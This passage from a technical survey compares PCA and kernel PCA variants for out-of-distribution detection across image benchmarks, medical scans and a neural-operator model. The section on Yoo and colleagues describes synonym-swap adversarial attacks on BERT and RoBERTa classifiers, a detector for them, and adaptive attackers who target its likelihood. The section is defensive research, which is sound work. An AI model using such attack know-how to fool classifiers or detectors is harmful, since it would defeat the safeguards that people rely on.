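Kernel PCA also improves the combined score of Guan and colleagues, which multiplies a reconstruction error by a score from the logits. With the energy score on the standard ResNet-50, replacing the linear error with the Fourier version lowered average FPR95 from 49.50% to 32.65%. With ReAct, it fell only from 18.66% to 17.68%.

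### Why a plain Gaussian kernel fails

Without step 1, the Fourier version had an average FPR95 of 94.88% and an AUROC of 50.60%, which is no better than chance. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the different lengths of ID and OOD feature vectors.

The scale of the distances probably matters too. In the earlier kNN example, normalising reduced the distance between an ID input and its neighbour from 10 to 1. With γ = 1, the kernel value is 0.37 at distance 1 but e⁻¹⁰⁰ at distance 10. Without normalising, every pair of inputs then looks equally unrelated, and the mapped coordinates behave like random numbers. A much smaller γ would avoid this, but the method approaches linear PCA as γ shrinks, and linear PCA also did badly on unnormalised features.

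Adding a non-linear kernel after normalising does not always help. With random maps, a Laplacian kernel, which uses the sum of absolute differences, had an average FPR95 of 62.54%, and a polynomial kernel had 68.01%. Both are worse than linear PCA on normalised features, which had 58.40%.

Fang and colleagues also computed scores from the kernel matrix, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and these detected OOD inputs less well than those from the explicit maps. Their matrix formula differs from the true reconstruction error, so this result isn't evidence that approximating the kernel helps. The formula multiplies each discarded coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue and omits any part of Φ(z) outside the span of the mapped training vectors.

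### Landmarks chosen from uncertain images

In their 2025 extension, Fang and colleagues replaced the random map with the Nyström method, which builds the map from kernel values between an input and a small set of training vectors called landmarks. Their ImageNet landmarks were the 2,048 training images with the lowest log-sum of logits, which are the images the classifier is least sure about. Average FPR95 on the standard ResNet-50 fell to 38.15%.

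The gain over random Fourier features comes entirely from the choice of landmarks. With randomly drawn landmarks, FPR95 was 49.94%, slightly worse than the Fourier version's 48.60%. With the most confidently classified images as landmarks, FPR95 rose to 58.23%, almost the same as linear PCA on normalised features. The method therefore benefits from information in the classifier's outputs, which the other reconstruction errors in this comparison don't use.

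The advantage over simpler scores depends on the network. On a vision transformer, the length-normalised Mahalanobis score beat both kernel versions.

| Score, vision transformer on ImageNet | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 56.75% | 86.65% |
| Kernel PCA, Fourier | 51.25% | 87.34% |
| Kernel PCA, Nyström | 41.92% | 88.92% |
| Length-normalised Mahalanobis | 40.28% | 91.28% |
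| Both kernel versions combined | 32.20% | 88.59% |

The combined score, which Fang and colleagues call the new state of the art, is the best only on FPR95. On Textures, it did worse than either kernel version alone.

### Cost per query

Fang and colleagues measured the cost of scoring one image with the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, once its features are available.

| Detector | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
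| kNN over all training vectors | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| Kernel PCA, Fourier, M = 4,096 | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |
| Kernel PCA, Nyström, 2,048 landmarks | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB |

The 2024 paper reports lower figures for the Fourier version, 0.086 ms and 29 MiB. The 29 MiB includes the projection matrix and the mean but not the random vectors ωᵢ, which take up another 32 MiB.

kNN compares poorly here because it searches the entire training set. Sun and colleagues found that searching a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors detected OOD inputs just as well. These roughly 12,800 vectors take up 100 MiB and need 26 million multiplications per query. The Fourier version needs 8 million for the map and up to 17 million for the projection, so the two methods need about the same amount of computation.

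### A robust density for altered sentences

Kernel PCA can also be used before fitting a density. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) does this to detect sentences in which an attacker has swapped words for near-synonyms until the classifier gets them wrong. The swaps roughly preserve the meaning, so this tests for tampering rather than for unfamiliar topics.

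Yoo and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 768 features, as classifiers. The smallest eigenvalues of the models' class covariances were around 10⁻¹², which makes a Mahalanobis distance numerically unstable. The researchers reduced the features to 100 dimensions by kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel, then fitted one Gaussian per class. To limit the influence of unusual training sentences, they estimated each covariance with the minimum covariance determinant method. Among subsets containing slightly more than half the vectors, this method uses the one whose covariance has the smallest determinant. They classified a sentence as altered if its likelihood was low.

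The table gives AUROCs (%) for one widely used attack, TextFooler. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and AG-News contains news items.

| Dataset and model | Gaussian, all 768 features | Gaussian after kernel PCA | Robust Gaussian after kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 94.5 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 94.0 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| AG-News, BERT | 93.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| AG-News, RoBERTa | 94.1 | 96.1 | 95.7 |
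| SST-2, BERT | 79.8 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 84.4 | 87.8 | 90.4 |

The reduction helped in every row of the first two columns, which compare the same kind of density with and without it. Few studies make this comparison. The benefit can be larger at a fixed threshold. On SST-2 with BERT, at a 10% false alarm rate, the share of altered sentences caught rose from 33.3% to 61.3%, and the robust covariance raised it to 66.1%. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the non-linear map from the effect of using fewer directions. With eigenvalues as small as 10⁻¹², shrinkage might also have achieved part of the gain.

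The detector is weaker against an attacker who knows about it. When the attack continued after the classifier first made a mistake, AUROC on IMDB with BERT fell from 97.7% to 94.7%. An attacker with full access to the model can target the likelihood directly, though Yoo and colleagues found that the resulting text had more grammatical errors and was further from the original meaning.

### Routing inputs in a neural-operator model

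Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani (2026) used kernel PCA in *SLE-FNO* to choose which part of a model handles each input. The model is a neural operator, a network that maps one physical field to another, and it predicts the shear stress on the wall of a bulging artery from images of a substance carried by the blood. After training it on a large dataset, A, they added a small correction layer for each of three later datasets, B, C and D, which had different artery shapes and blood flows. Each dataset has its own kernel PCA detector, fitted to the input images rather than to network features. A new input is assigned to the dataset whose detector reconstructs it with the lowest error.

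Over ten runs, the detectors assigned 456 of 460 test inputs (99.1%) to the correct dataset. However, 400 of those inputs came from dataset A and only 20 from each of the other three. All four errors were inputs from D assigned to A, so accuracy on D was 80%. Elhadidy and colleagues suggest that the detector for A, fitted to 160 examples instead of 8, covers a broader region and accepts inputs from smaller datasets. They also chose the number of components (ten for A and four for each of the others) by accuracy on the test inputs, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

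Recognising a new dataset is harder than choosing among known ones. To detect new datasets, Elhadidy and colleagues set a threshold at a percentile of the training errors. Catching every input from an unseen dataset reduced routing accuracy by about 7%. Training errors are a poor guide for setting this threshold. Eight training vectors span at most seven directions after centring, so with four components retained, their residuals lie in at most three. A new input from the same source can also deviate in any of the roughly 4,000 other directions.

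### Setting the kernel without OOD examples

Linear PCA has one main setting, m. Kernel PCA adds the type of kernel, its width γ, and the number of random features or landmarks. Fang and colleagues found that more random features or landmarks improved detection, so this number can be as large as the computing budget allows. The best m depends on the feature map. Linear PCA on normalised features worked well when it kept about 90% of the variance, the Nyström version needed more than 99%, and the Fourier version did best on ImageNet with a moderate share.

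The width is harder to choose. Detection was worse when γ was too large or too small, and the Nyström version was much more sensitive to it than the Fourier version. A user can rule out the extremes with ID data. Squared distances between normalised vectors lie between 0 and 4, so at γ = 0.01 every kernel value is between 0.96 and 1, and the method is close to linear PCA. At γ = 100, two vectors only 30° apart have a kernel value of about 2 × 10⁻¹², so nearly all inputs look unrelated. That still leaves a wide range, and the published sensitivity curves were measured on the test OOD sets, which a user wouldn't have.

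Trying more settings also increases the inflation from reporting the best result. Five widths with each of five values of m would raise that inflation from 1.4 points in the earlier example to about 2.

Fang and colleagues set the width using only ID images and their labels. They trained a Gaussian process, a probabilistic classifier built on the same kernel, to classify the ID images, and used the kernel parameters it learned. On the standard ResNet-50, replacing hand-tuned kernels with learned ones lowered average FPR95 over the four OOD sets from 48.60% to 42.36% for the Fourier version, with half as many random features, and from 38.15% to 32.34% for the Nyström version. However, good ID classification doesn't guarantee good detection, and the user still has to choose m.

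## Reduced against full features on image-classification benchmarks

The most direct test of PCA is to compare an existing score with and without it, keeping everything else fixed. Lakkapragada and colleagues did this in January 2024 with the networks that OpenOOD v1.5 supplies. They took the features just before the output layer and computed three scores on both the full and reduced versions: the Mahalanobis score with a tied covariance, the kNN score and the relative Mahalanobis distance. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) evaluates a new detector on the same four ID sets, using the same ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks and some newer ones.

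### Three scores with and without PCA

Each cell gives the AUROC in per cent, first with full features and then after PCA. Lakkapragada and colleagues kept 128 components on the three smaller ID sets. On ImageNet-1K they kept 512 for the Mahalanobis score, 1,024 for kNN and 2,048 for the relative Mahalanobis distance.

| ID set and OOD group | Mahalanobis | kNN | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
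| CIFAR-10, near | 84.20 → 85.67 | 90.64 → 90.65 | 89.80 → 89.80 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 89.72 → 89.96 | 92.96 → 92.96 | 92.20 → 92.51 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 58.69 → 73.68 | 80.18 → 80.28 | 80.15 → 80.12 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 69.39 → 80.39 | 82.40 → 82.25 | 82.92 → 83.04 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 61.93 → 73.48 | 81.57 → 81.58 | 82.57 → 82.70 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 74.72 → 82.54 | 93.16 → 93.00 | 88.06 → 88.61 |
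| ImageNet-1K, near | 55.44 → 53.78 | 71.10 → 68.82 | 76.99 → 77.08 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 74.25 → 70.79 | 90.18 → 85.93 | 86.38 → 87.05 |

PCA produced large gains only for the Mahalanobis score, with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 as the in-distribution sets. On these sets it raised AUROC by 8 to 15 points, while the standard deviation between training runs was at most 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was smaller than that variation.

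Estimation error probably didn't cause the gain on CIFAR-100, where the tied covariance is estimated from 50,000 images. If the features were Gaussian, a new ID input would have an expected squared distance of about 518 instead of 512, by the same reasoning as Hotelling's formula. An error of 1% can't account for 15 points of AUROC. More likely, most of the 384 discarded directions added variation to the score without separating OOD inputs from ID ones.

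The relative Mahalanobis distance supports this reading. It already cancels the directions in which the class means coincide, and PCA hardly changed it. With full features, it beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score by 21 points on CIFAR-100 near-OOD images, and applying PCA to the ordinary score closed 15 points of that gap. On this network, PCA therefore partly substitutes for subtracting the distance to the overall mean.

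Lakkapragada and colleagues explain their gains differently, by arguing that distances become more meaningful in fewer dimensions. That argument ought to apply to kNN as well, but on the three smaller sets kNN gained at most 0.10 points. Unwhitened distances depend so little on the low-variance directions that a small change is what one would expect. (The standard deviations printed for kNN after PCA are identical to those for plain kNN in all six cells, so they may be copies and not new measurements.)

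### What went wrong on ImageNet-1K

The relative Mahalanobis run on ImageNet-1K kept 2,048 components, which is all of them. Its full-feature AUROCs match those Zhang and colleagues report for OpenOOD's ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, so PCA only rotates the axes and, in exact arithmetic, leaves the score unchanged. The far-OOD gain of 0.67 points must come from the computation, perhaps from rounding when the software inverts a nearly singular covariance, or from some difference between the two programs. This gain roughly indicates how much these figures can change for reasons other than dropping components. Every change in kNN and relative Mahalanobis on the three smaller ID sets is smaller than 0.67 points.

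The other two scores, Mahalanobis and kNN, got worse, and lost class structure does not adequately explain either drop. For the Mahalanobis score, PCA kept 512 components, too few to hold the 999 directions that a thousand class means can span. But it also kept too few on ImageNet-200, 128 for up to 199 directions, and there the score improved by 11.55 points on near-OOD images. For kNN, PCA kept 1,024 components, enough to hold all 999 directions, and the score still fell by 4.25 points on far-OOD images.

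Lakkapragada and colleagues conjecture that kNN lost "critical dimensions". That may be right, though it is odd that the lowest-variance half of the components should matter so much to a distance that gives them little weight. The order of normalisation and PCA may also have affected the result. OpenOOD's kNN normalises the feature vectors, as Sun and colleagues do, but the description of the PCA version does not mention this step.

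ReMaD improved on the full Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet with CLIP-type networks, so the dataset itself is not what prevents a truncated score from working. A curve of AUROC against m, up to all 2,048 components, would show whether 512 was just a bad choice for the ResNet-50. Without that curve, it is hard to say much about this case.

The choice of m is a problem for the whole table because Lakkapragada and colleagues give no rule for it. They seem to have tried several values, since they use three different counts for the same ImageNet-1K features. If they compared these values on the test images, the reported gains could be inflated by about a point, as in the earlier example. That is far too little to explain the gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, but more than enough to explain every gain for kNN and relative Mahalanobis.

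### Where the repaired score ranks

PCA greatly improved a poor Mahalanobis score, but in all eight rows of the table the result was still below both kNN and relative Mahalanobis with full features. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis after PCA reached 73.68%, against 80.18% for kNN and 80.15% for relative Mahalanobis. For ImageNet-200, the figures were 73.48%, 81.57% and 82.57%, respectively.

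It also scored lower than the classifier's top class probability in seven of the eight rows. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the top class probability reached 80.27% on CIFAR-100 near-OOD images and 83.34% on ImageNet-200, and it doesn't require a covariance, stored vectors or a choice of m. The exception is far-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, where the top class probability reached only 77.76%.

Lakkapragada and colleagues describe their kNN and relative Mahalanobis results as new records among the 20 detectors in the benchmark that work on an already trained network. kNN rose from 90.64% to 90.65% on near-OOD detection for CIFAR-10, and relative Mahalanobis rose from 82.92% to 83.04% on far-OOD detection for CIFAR-100. The full-feature versions already held both records, and the gains are well within the variation between training runs.

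ViM, which combines the length of the PCA residual with the logits, has mixed results on the same benchmark. Its far-OOD AUROC was 93.48% on CIFAR-10 and 92.68% on ImageNet-1K, both higher than kNN's. Its near-OOD AUROC was only 74.98% on CIFAR-100 and 72.08% on ImageNet-1K, both lower than the AUROC from using the top class probability as the score. For these networks, the directions PCA discards seem useful mainly for detecting images that look quite unlike the training set.

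No detector was best on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues note that kNN does well on the small ID sets but has no clear advantage on the large ones, while ReAct and ASH, which alter the feature values before computing a score from the logits, show the opposite pattern. ASH had the highest AUROCs on ImageNet-1K (78.17% near-OOD and 95.74% far-OOD) but a near-OOD AUROC of only 75.27% on CIFAR-10. So a detector's rank on one ID set is a poor predictor of its rank on another, whether or not it uses PCA.

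### How the effect of PCA depends on the network

OpenOOD's main results use one type of network per ID set, whereas Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) varied both the network and its training in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested 22 scores on 280 copies of VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and 40 copies of a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and TinyImageNet. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID set in CLIP's feature space.

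The main metric is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. To compute it, one accepts inputs one at a time, from highest to lowest detector confidence, and records at each step the OOD inputs accepted so far as a share of all inputs. AUGRC is the average of these shares, so lower is better. The test excludes misclassified ID images. The figures below are in thousandths. If half of the inputs are OOD, lowering AUGRC by 10 thousandths is equivalent to raising AUROC by 4 points.

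The PCA step keeps enough components to explain a set share of the variance, then maps the result back to the original length. Mapping back adds no information. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned the number of components on ID data only. In the table, a positive number means PCA lowered AUGRC, and the brackets show in how many of the paired comparisons PCA did better. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a similarity to the nearest training vectors. CTM is the largest cosine between the feature vector and the output layer's weights for any class. pNML estimates how much the output layer could change if refitted with the new input included.

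| Score | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | +24.1 (50 of 64) | −3.56 (9 of 32) |
| NNGuide | +0.16 (63 of 96) | −0.08 (14 of 32) |
| CTM | +0.34 (70 of 88) | −0.28 (13 of 32) |
| Energy | +0.01 (47 of 96) | +0.63 (28 of 32) |
| pNML | −18.3 (2 of 40) | −20.2 (2 of 32) |

The VGG-13 results are consistent with those from OpenOOD. PCA improved the Mahalanobis score by the equivalent of almost 10 AUROC points and barely changed the nearest-neighbour score. Even with PCA, the Mahalanobis score was always worse than the best score by a statistically significant margin.

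On the vision transformer, PCA made the Mahalanobis score worse in 23 of 32 comparisons. The average loss is small and could be chance (p = 0.098), but there is no sign of the gain seen on VGG-13. PCA made pNML much worse on both networks. pNML gives high scores to inputs that deviate in directions where the training features hardly vary, and PCA removes those directions.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that PCA helps on VGG-13 by changing where OOD features land, because their measures of how tightly the ID classes cluster barely changed. This is true of most of the measures, but on CIFAR-100 the ratio of within-class to between-class variation roughly tripled after PCA, from 0.0079 to 0.0259, so PCA did change how the ID features cluster there.

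### Which PCA-based scores lead, and on which networks

PCA's reconstruction error can also serve as the OOD score. On VGG-13, the PCA and kernel PCA errors were not among the scores that usually performed best. Energy and the largest logit most often performed best on near-OOD images, while scores based on angles or on distances to the decision boundaries did so on images less similar to the ID set.

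On the vision transformer, scores that measure the residual did much better:

- Near-OOD had no dominant type. The PCA error, ViM, pNML, NNGuide, the largest logit and the length-normalised Mahalanobis score each reached the leading group on some ID set.
- On the mid group, the kernel PCA error was in the leading group for three of the four ID sets.
- On far-OOD images, pNML, ViM and ViM's residual on its own led most often.

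This is consistent with the loss in the Mahalanobis score. If the discarded directions hold much of the signal on these transformers, dropping them should worsen detection and scoring them should improve it. Fitting the subspace to the predicted class instead of to all classes together improved the PCA error further, by 11.6 thousandths on the transformer and 38.6 thousandths on VGG-13, where it did better in all 32 comparisons.

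Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to neural collapse, which is much weaker in the transformers. One of their measures compares the class means with the output layer's weights, and is 0 if the two line up perfectly and 2 if they are unrelated. The measure ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 across ID sets for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. They think the transformers retain directions from pre-training that the new task doesn't use, and that these directions reveal OOD images.

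The study can't separate the effect of network type from that of pre-training, because every VGG-13 was trained from scratch and every transformer was pre-trained. The transformers' ImageNet pre-training also included the kinds of object in TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets for the CIFAR networks. But training matters even within one type of network. When VGG-13 was trained with Deep Gamblers, a method that adds an option to abstain, the full-feature Mahalanobis score entered the leading group on some far-OOD sets.

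If collapse determines which score works, one could choose a detector by measuring collapse, without any OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple predictor on eight collapse measures from the VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist scores for ResNet-18s. The gap to the true best score was 55% to 80% smaller for the best score on the shortlist than for CTM, the strongest single choice. But on 47 ImageNet networks and on the fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

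### Normalising the length of full features

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ improves the same detector by normalising feature length, without dropping any directions. The table compares average FPR95 (%) on OpenOOD's test sets, and every result uses full features.

| Score | 44 ImageNet networks | 8 CIFAR-100 networks | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 52.7 | 62.1 | 80.6 |
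| kNN | 48.9 | 50.9 | 76.6 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 52.5 | 79.5 |
| Length-normalised Mahalanobis | 34.9 | 44.1 | 72.9 |

The normalised score overtook kNN, unlike the PCA version on OpenOOD. It was the best of the 16 scores on 30 of the 44 ImageNet networks. Normalising also lowered the average for relative Mahalanobis there from 41.8% to 38.9%. This gain was smaller, as expected if the two repairs partly overlap. The ResNet-18 comparison with Lakkapragada and colleagues is indirect because the networks and metrics differ.

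Normalising works by making the tied covariance describe each class better. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. For SwinV2-B, normalising cut this departure from 0.26 to 0.12. It also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ID images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalising and 728 afterwards.

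The clearest improvement was on synthetic noise and plain-coloured images, which ought to be easy to detect. These images often produce short feature vectors. On SwinV2-B, the ordinary Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 10% or more on 10 of 17 such sets, while the normalised score was below 10% on all 17.

Normalising did not help where feature lengths already matched what is expected under a Gaussian. One vision transformer had a variance mismatch of only 0.05, which normalising left unchanged, and its average FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. A ResNet-50 also got slightly worse, from 49.5% to 52.0%. For another ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss, FPR95 fell from 95.5%, no better than chance, to 44.5%.

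These ResNet-50 results affect how to interpret the ImageNet-1K rows of the PCA comparison. The plain Mahalanobis score was the best of all 16 scores on the first network, which classifies 80.9% of ImageNet images correctly, but among the worst in the benchmark on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, which classifies 76.18% correctly. The architecture and OOD sets are the same, so whether a Mahalanobis score needs correcting at all depends heavily on how the network was trained.

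Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested normalising and PCA on the same types of network. On VGG-13, normalising improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons and PCA in 78%. On the vision transformer, the figures were 61% and 28%. The two sets of comparisons are not identical, and the study did not apply PCA to normalised features, but normalising looks like the safer change to try first, particularly as it has no setting to tune. The normalised Mahalanobis score still rarely reached the leading group at CIFAR scale. On the 47 ImageNet networks, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, compared with 6% for the plain Mahalanobis score.

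This ranking does not include Gaussian mixtures. Müller and Hein report that mixtures have worked in small settings with changes to the network's training, but that attempts to fit them to an already trained ImageNet network had not succeeded.

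## Medical scans, where features far outnumber examples

A CIFAR-10 classifier has 50,000 training images for its 512 features. Networks that outline organs in three-dimensional medical scans have more features than training scans, because each scan yields far more features than a CIFAR-10 image and hospitals have few labelled scans. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, Woodland and colleagues (2023) applied a Mahalanobis score to a network that marks the liver in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. The network computes 768 features at each position of an 8 × 4 × 4 grid, or 98,304 per scan, and was trained on 337 scans.

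Once centred, 337 feature vectors span at most 336 of their 98,304 dimensions. Their covariance matrix therefore has zero variance in at least 97,968 directions and cannot be inverted.

### Distances of over a billion

Woodland and colleagues computed an inverse anyway, which took 72 minutes and filled 75.5 GB. The average distance was 1,203 for the training scans, 1.47 billion for test scans that the network segmented well and 1.52 billion for those it segmented badly. AUROC was 51%, about the same as guessing.

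Rounding error probably explains these figures. A generalised inverse would give every training scan the same squared distance of about 336, and the reported 1,203 matches neither that nor its square root. In computer arithmetic, directions in which the training scans don't vary get tiny variances instead of zero. Dividing by these greatly magnifies any part of a new scan that lies outside the span of the training scans, and nearly every new scan has such a part, whether or not the network can segment it. Because the calculation had broken down, the 51% is weak evidence of how a properly regularised score on the full features would perform. The study doesn't include shrinkage, which would have been a fairer baseline.

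Reducing the features first made a large difference:

| Reduction before the Mahalanobis score | Features left | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,304 | 51% |
| Average pooling, best setting | 2,304 | 76% |
| UMAP | 2 | 79% |
| t-SNE | 2 | 82% |
| PCA | 2 | 90% |

Average pooling replaces blocks of neighbouring grid positions with their averages. The other two alternatives to PCA are non-linear methods used mostly to visualise data. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) places the points so that close neighbours in the full space stay close. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in fewer dimensions to preserve those links as far as possible. Both methods involve randomness, so their results are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Standard t-SNE also has no formula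 for placing a new scan, which makes it awkward to use in a detector that runs daily.

All ten pooling settings left at least 2,304 features, so the pooled covariance had no true inverse either. The PCA, UMAP and t-SNE versions had fewer features than training scans. This difference may affect the ranking more than how well each method preserves the features.

### What 27 test scans can show

The study counts a scan as OOD if the network's segmentation has a Dice score below 95%. The Dice score is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. If the network and a doctor each mark 1,500 ml of liver and agree on 1,400 ml, the score is 93%. This threshold gave 13 ID and 14 OOD scans, all from a hospital that had contributed nothing to the training set. The test therefore measures whether a distance predicts segmentation failure, not whether it shows that a scan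 comes from a different source than the training data.

An AUROC of 90% on 13 and 14 scans has a standard error of about 6 points. This understates the error because it treats the scans as independent. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, traces six of the test scans to a single patient with a large tumour. All six had noticeably high distances, although the quality of their segmentations varied widely. The gap between 90% and 51% is still too large to be due to chance, but the order of PCA, t-SNE and UMAP could easily change with a different set of 27 scans.

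The number of components came from a sweep over the same scans. With 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 components, the AUROCs were 90%, 70%, 73%, 87%, 86%, 82%, 89% and 93%. The best setting was 256, but the 2023 paper emphasises the result with two. It seems unlikely that adding the third and fourth components causes a real 20-point loss that disappears by the sixteenth. By the earlier calculation, if all eight settings were equally good, an error of 6 points would inflate the best result by roughly 4 to 9 points.

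The results also depend on the threshold. With two components, a threshold that caught three-quarters of the failures raised one false alarm among the 13 good scans, while one that caught 90% raised five.

A small number of components may be enough because the leading ones seem to reflect source and image quality, both of which could affect segmentation. On the first two components, the training scans cluster by the dataset they came from, and 26 blurry scans from one dataset lie more than two standard deviations out. Woodland and colleagues also report that 18 of 23 scans with imaging artefacts fell outside the one-standard-deviation ellipse, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since 61% of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies outside that ellipse.

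### Four networks and two scores

The 2024 version adds a kNN score and three more liver networks. One is a Swin UNETR, like the original network, but trained on 371 MRI scans. Another is an nnU-net, a widely used network that configures itself to the data, trained on the same 371 scans. The third is an nnU-net trained on 2,840 computed tomography (CT) scans. The new networks are tested on 352 MRI scans from 71 patients and on 248 CT scans.

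Each cell gives the AUROC in per cent for the Mahalanobis score / kNN, at the best setting of each reduction. Woodland and colleagues had to average the nnU-nets' features over image windows before scoring, so "Full" is not quite accurate for those models.

| Network | ID / OOD test scans | Full features | Pooling | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, 337 MRI scans | 13 / 14 | 48 / 87 | 82 / 94 | 93 / 90 | 77 / 83 |
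| Swin UNETR, 371 MRI scans | 345 / 7 | 53 / 76 | 64 / 87 | 85 / 84 | 68 / 78 |
| nnU-net, 371 MRI scans | 3 / 349 | 69 / 96 | 85 / 98 | 96 / 98 | 82 / 96 |
| nnU-net, 2,840 CT scans | 226 / 22 | 41 / 52 | 59 / 54 | 56 / 55 | 68 / 65 |

With the Mahalanobis score, either PCA or UMAP beat pooling on all four networks. With kNN, pooling, which needs no fitting, was at least as good as PCA on the three MRI networks.

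The most striking improvement was on the MRI nnU-net, where replacing the Mahalanobis score with kNN, without PCA, raised AUROC from 69% to 96% and cut the time to score 352 scans from over an hour to 7 seconds. But only three of those scans reached a Dice score of 95%, so each determines a third of the AUROC. When Woodland and colleagues lowered the Dice cut-off to 80%, the same change raised AUROC from 58% to 72%. PCA with eight components also raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 96% at the original cut-off, and took about one second.

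### Too many dimensions, or the wrong shape?

Woodland and colleagues doubt that the features are Gaussian because kNN does better on full and pooled features. The features may well not be Gaussian, given how the training scans cluster by source, but that is probably not the main reason for kNN's advantage. If it were, the Mahalanobis score should still trail kNN after PCA, and it doesn't. The two scores are within three points of each other on every network.

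High dimension alone doesn't explain the results either. kNN worked reasonably well on the full MRI features, and PCA improved it by only 2 to 8 points across the four networks, compared with 15 to 45 points for the Mahalanobis score. The large gains occur where the Mahalanobis score needs an inverse covariance matrix that doesn't exist until PCA reduces the number of features. kNN doesn't use this inverse.

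The sweeps over m on the two networks with 371 training scans support this reading. For kNN, each figure uses the best of eight values of k.

| AUROC (%) by number of components | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, Mahalanobis | 60 | 57 | 80 | 84 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| Swin UNETR, kNN | 62 | 63 | 78 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| nnU-net, Mahalanobis | 88 | 65 | 96 | 91 | 89 | 81 | 85 | 84 |
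| nnU-net, kNN | 94 | 75 | 97 | 98 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 95 |

Between its peak and 256 components, the Mahalanobis score lost 10 points on one network and 12 on the other, while kNN lost 1 and 3. Covariance estimation error would produce this pattern. For 371 Gaussian training vectors, Hotelling's formula gives a new ID scan an expected squared distance of about 35 at 32 components, close to the ideal 32. At 256 components, the expected distance is about 840. The first network doesn't fit this explanation, because its Mahalanobis score peaked at 256 components with even fewer training scans, but that peak is hard to trust because there were only 27 test scans. On the CT network, AUROC stayed between 45% and 56% at every m. Estimation error is an unlikely cause there, given 2,840 training scans, and the leading components may contain little information about failure.

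Two components, the setting that had looked good in 2023, gave 60% on the second network and 45% on the CT network. Woodland and colleagues recommend choosing the reduction on a validation set, and warn that a few components may suffice for an organ as large as the liver but lose information about small structures such as tumours. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) raises the related objection that PCA introduces an inductive bias, a built-in assumption about which features matter.

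It's also unclear how useful these distances are for judging quality in general. When Woodland and colleagues split the test scans at the median Dice score, the best Mahalanobis version reached only 57%, 62% and 63% on the three newer networks. The higher figures on the two larger MRI tests come from cut-offs that isolate a few scans. A simpler score, the network's top class probability averaged over the scan, reached 96% on the first network and 72% on the CT one, beating every distance on both. On the other two networks it reached 57% and 45%, far below kNN.

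### Detecting shifts from brightness alone

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, applied PCA to brightness histograms instead of network features. Each histogram counts how many points of a scan fall into each band of brightness. PCA kept 99.99% of the variance, and the OOD score was either the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the nearest training scan.

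They compared this with six neural-network detectors on six chest CT tests and seven brain MRI tests. Some OOD sets came from other scanners, patient groups or body regions, and others contained artificial noise or distortion. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for both histogram scores and the two strongest neural-network detectors. One summarises a network's features by their singular values and finds the nearest training scan. The other, based on the best entry in a 2022 challenge, is a network trained to spot artificial anomalies.

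| Test | Histogram, nearest scan | Histogram, Mahalanobis | Singular values | Anomaly network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, average of six | 43 | 58 | 42 | 36 |
| Brain MRI, average of seven | 8 | 7 | 21 | 41 |
| Chest CT, other scanners | 88 | 85 | 89 | 73 |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 patients | 54 | 72 | 75 | 51 |
| Brain MRI, other scanners | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Overall, the nearest-scan histogram score had a mean FPR95 of 25%, compared with 31% for the singular values and 38% for the anomaly network. Disagreement between five segmentation networks did much worse, at 68% on CT and 81% on MRI.

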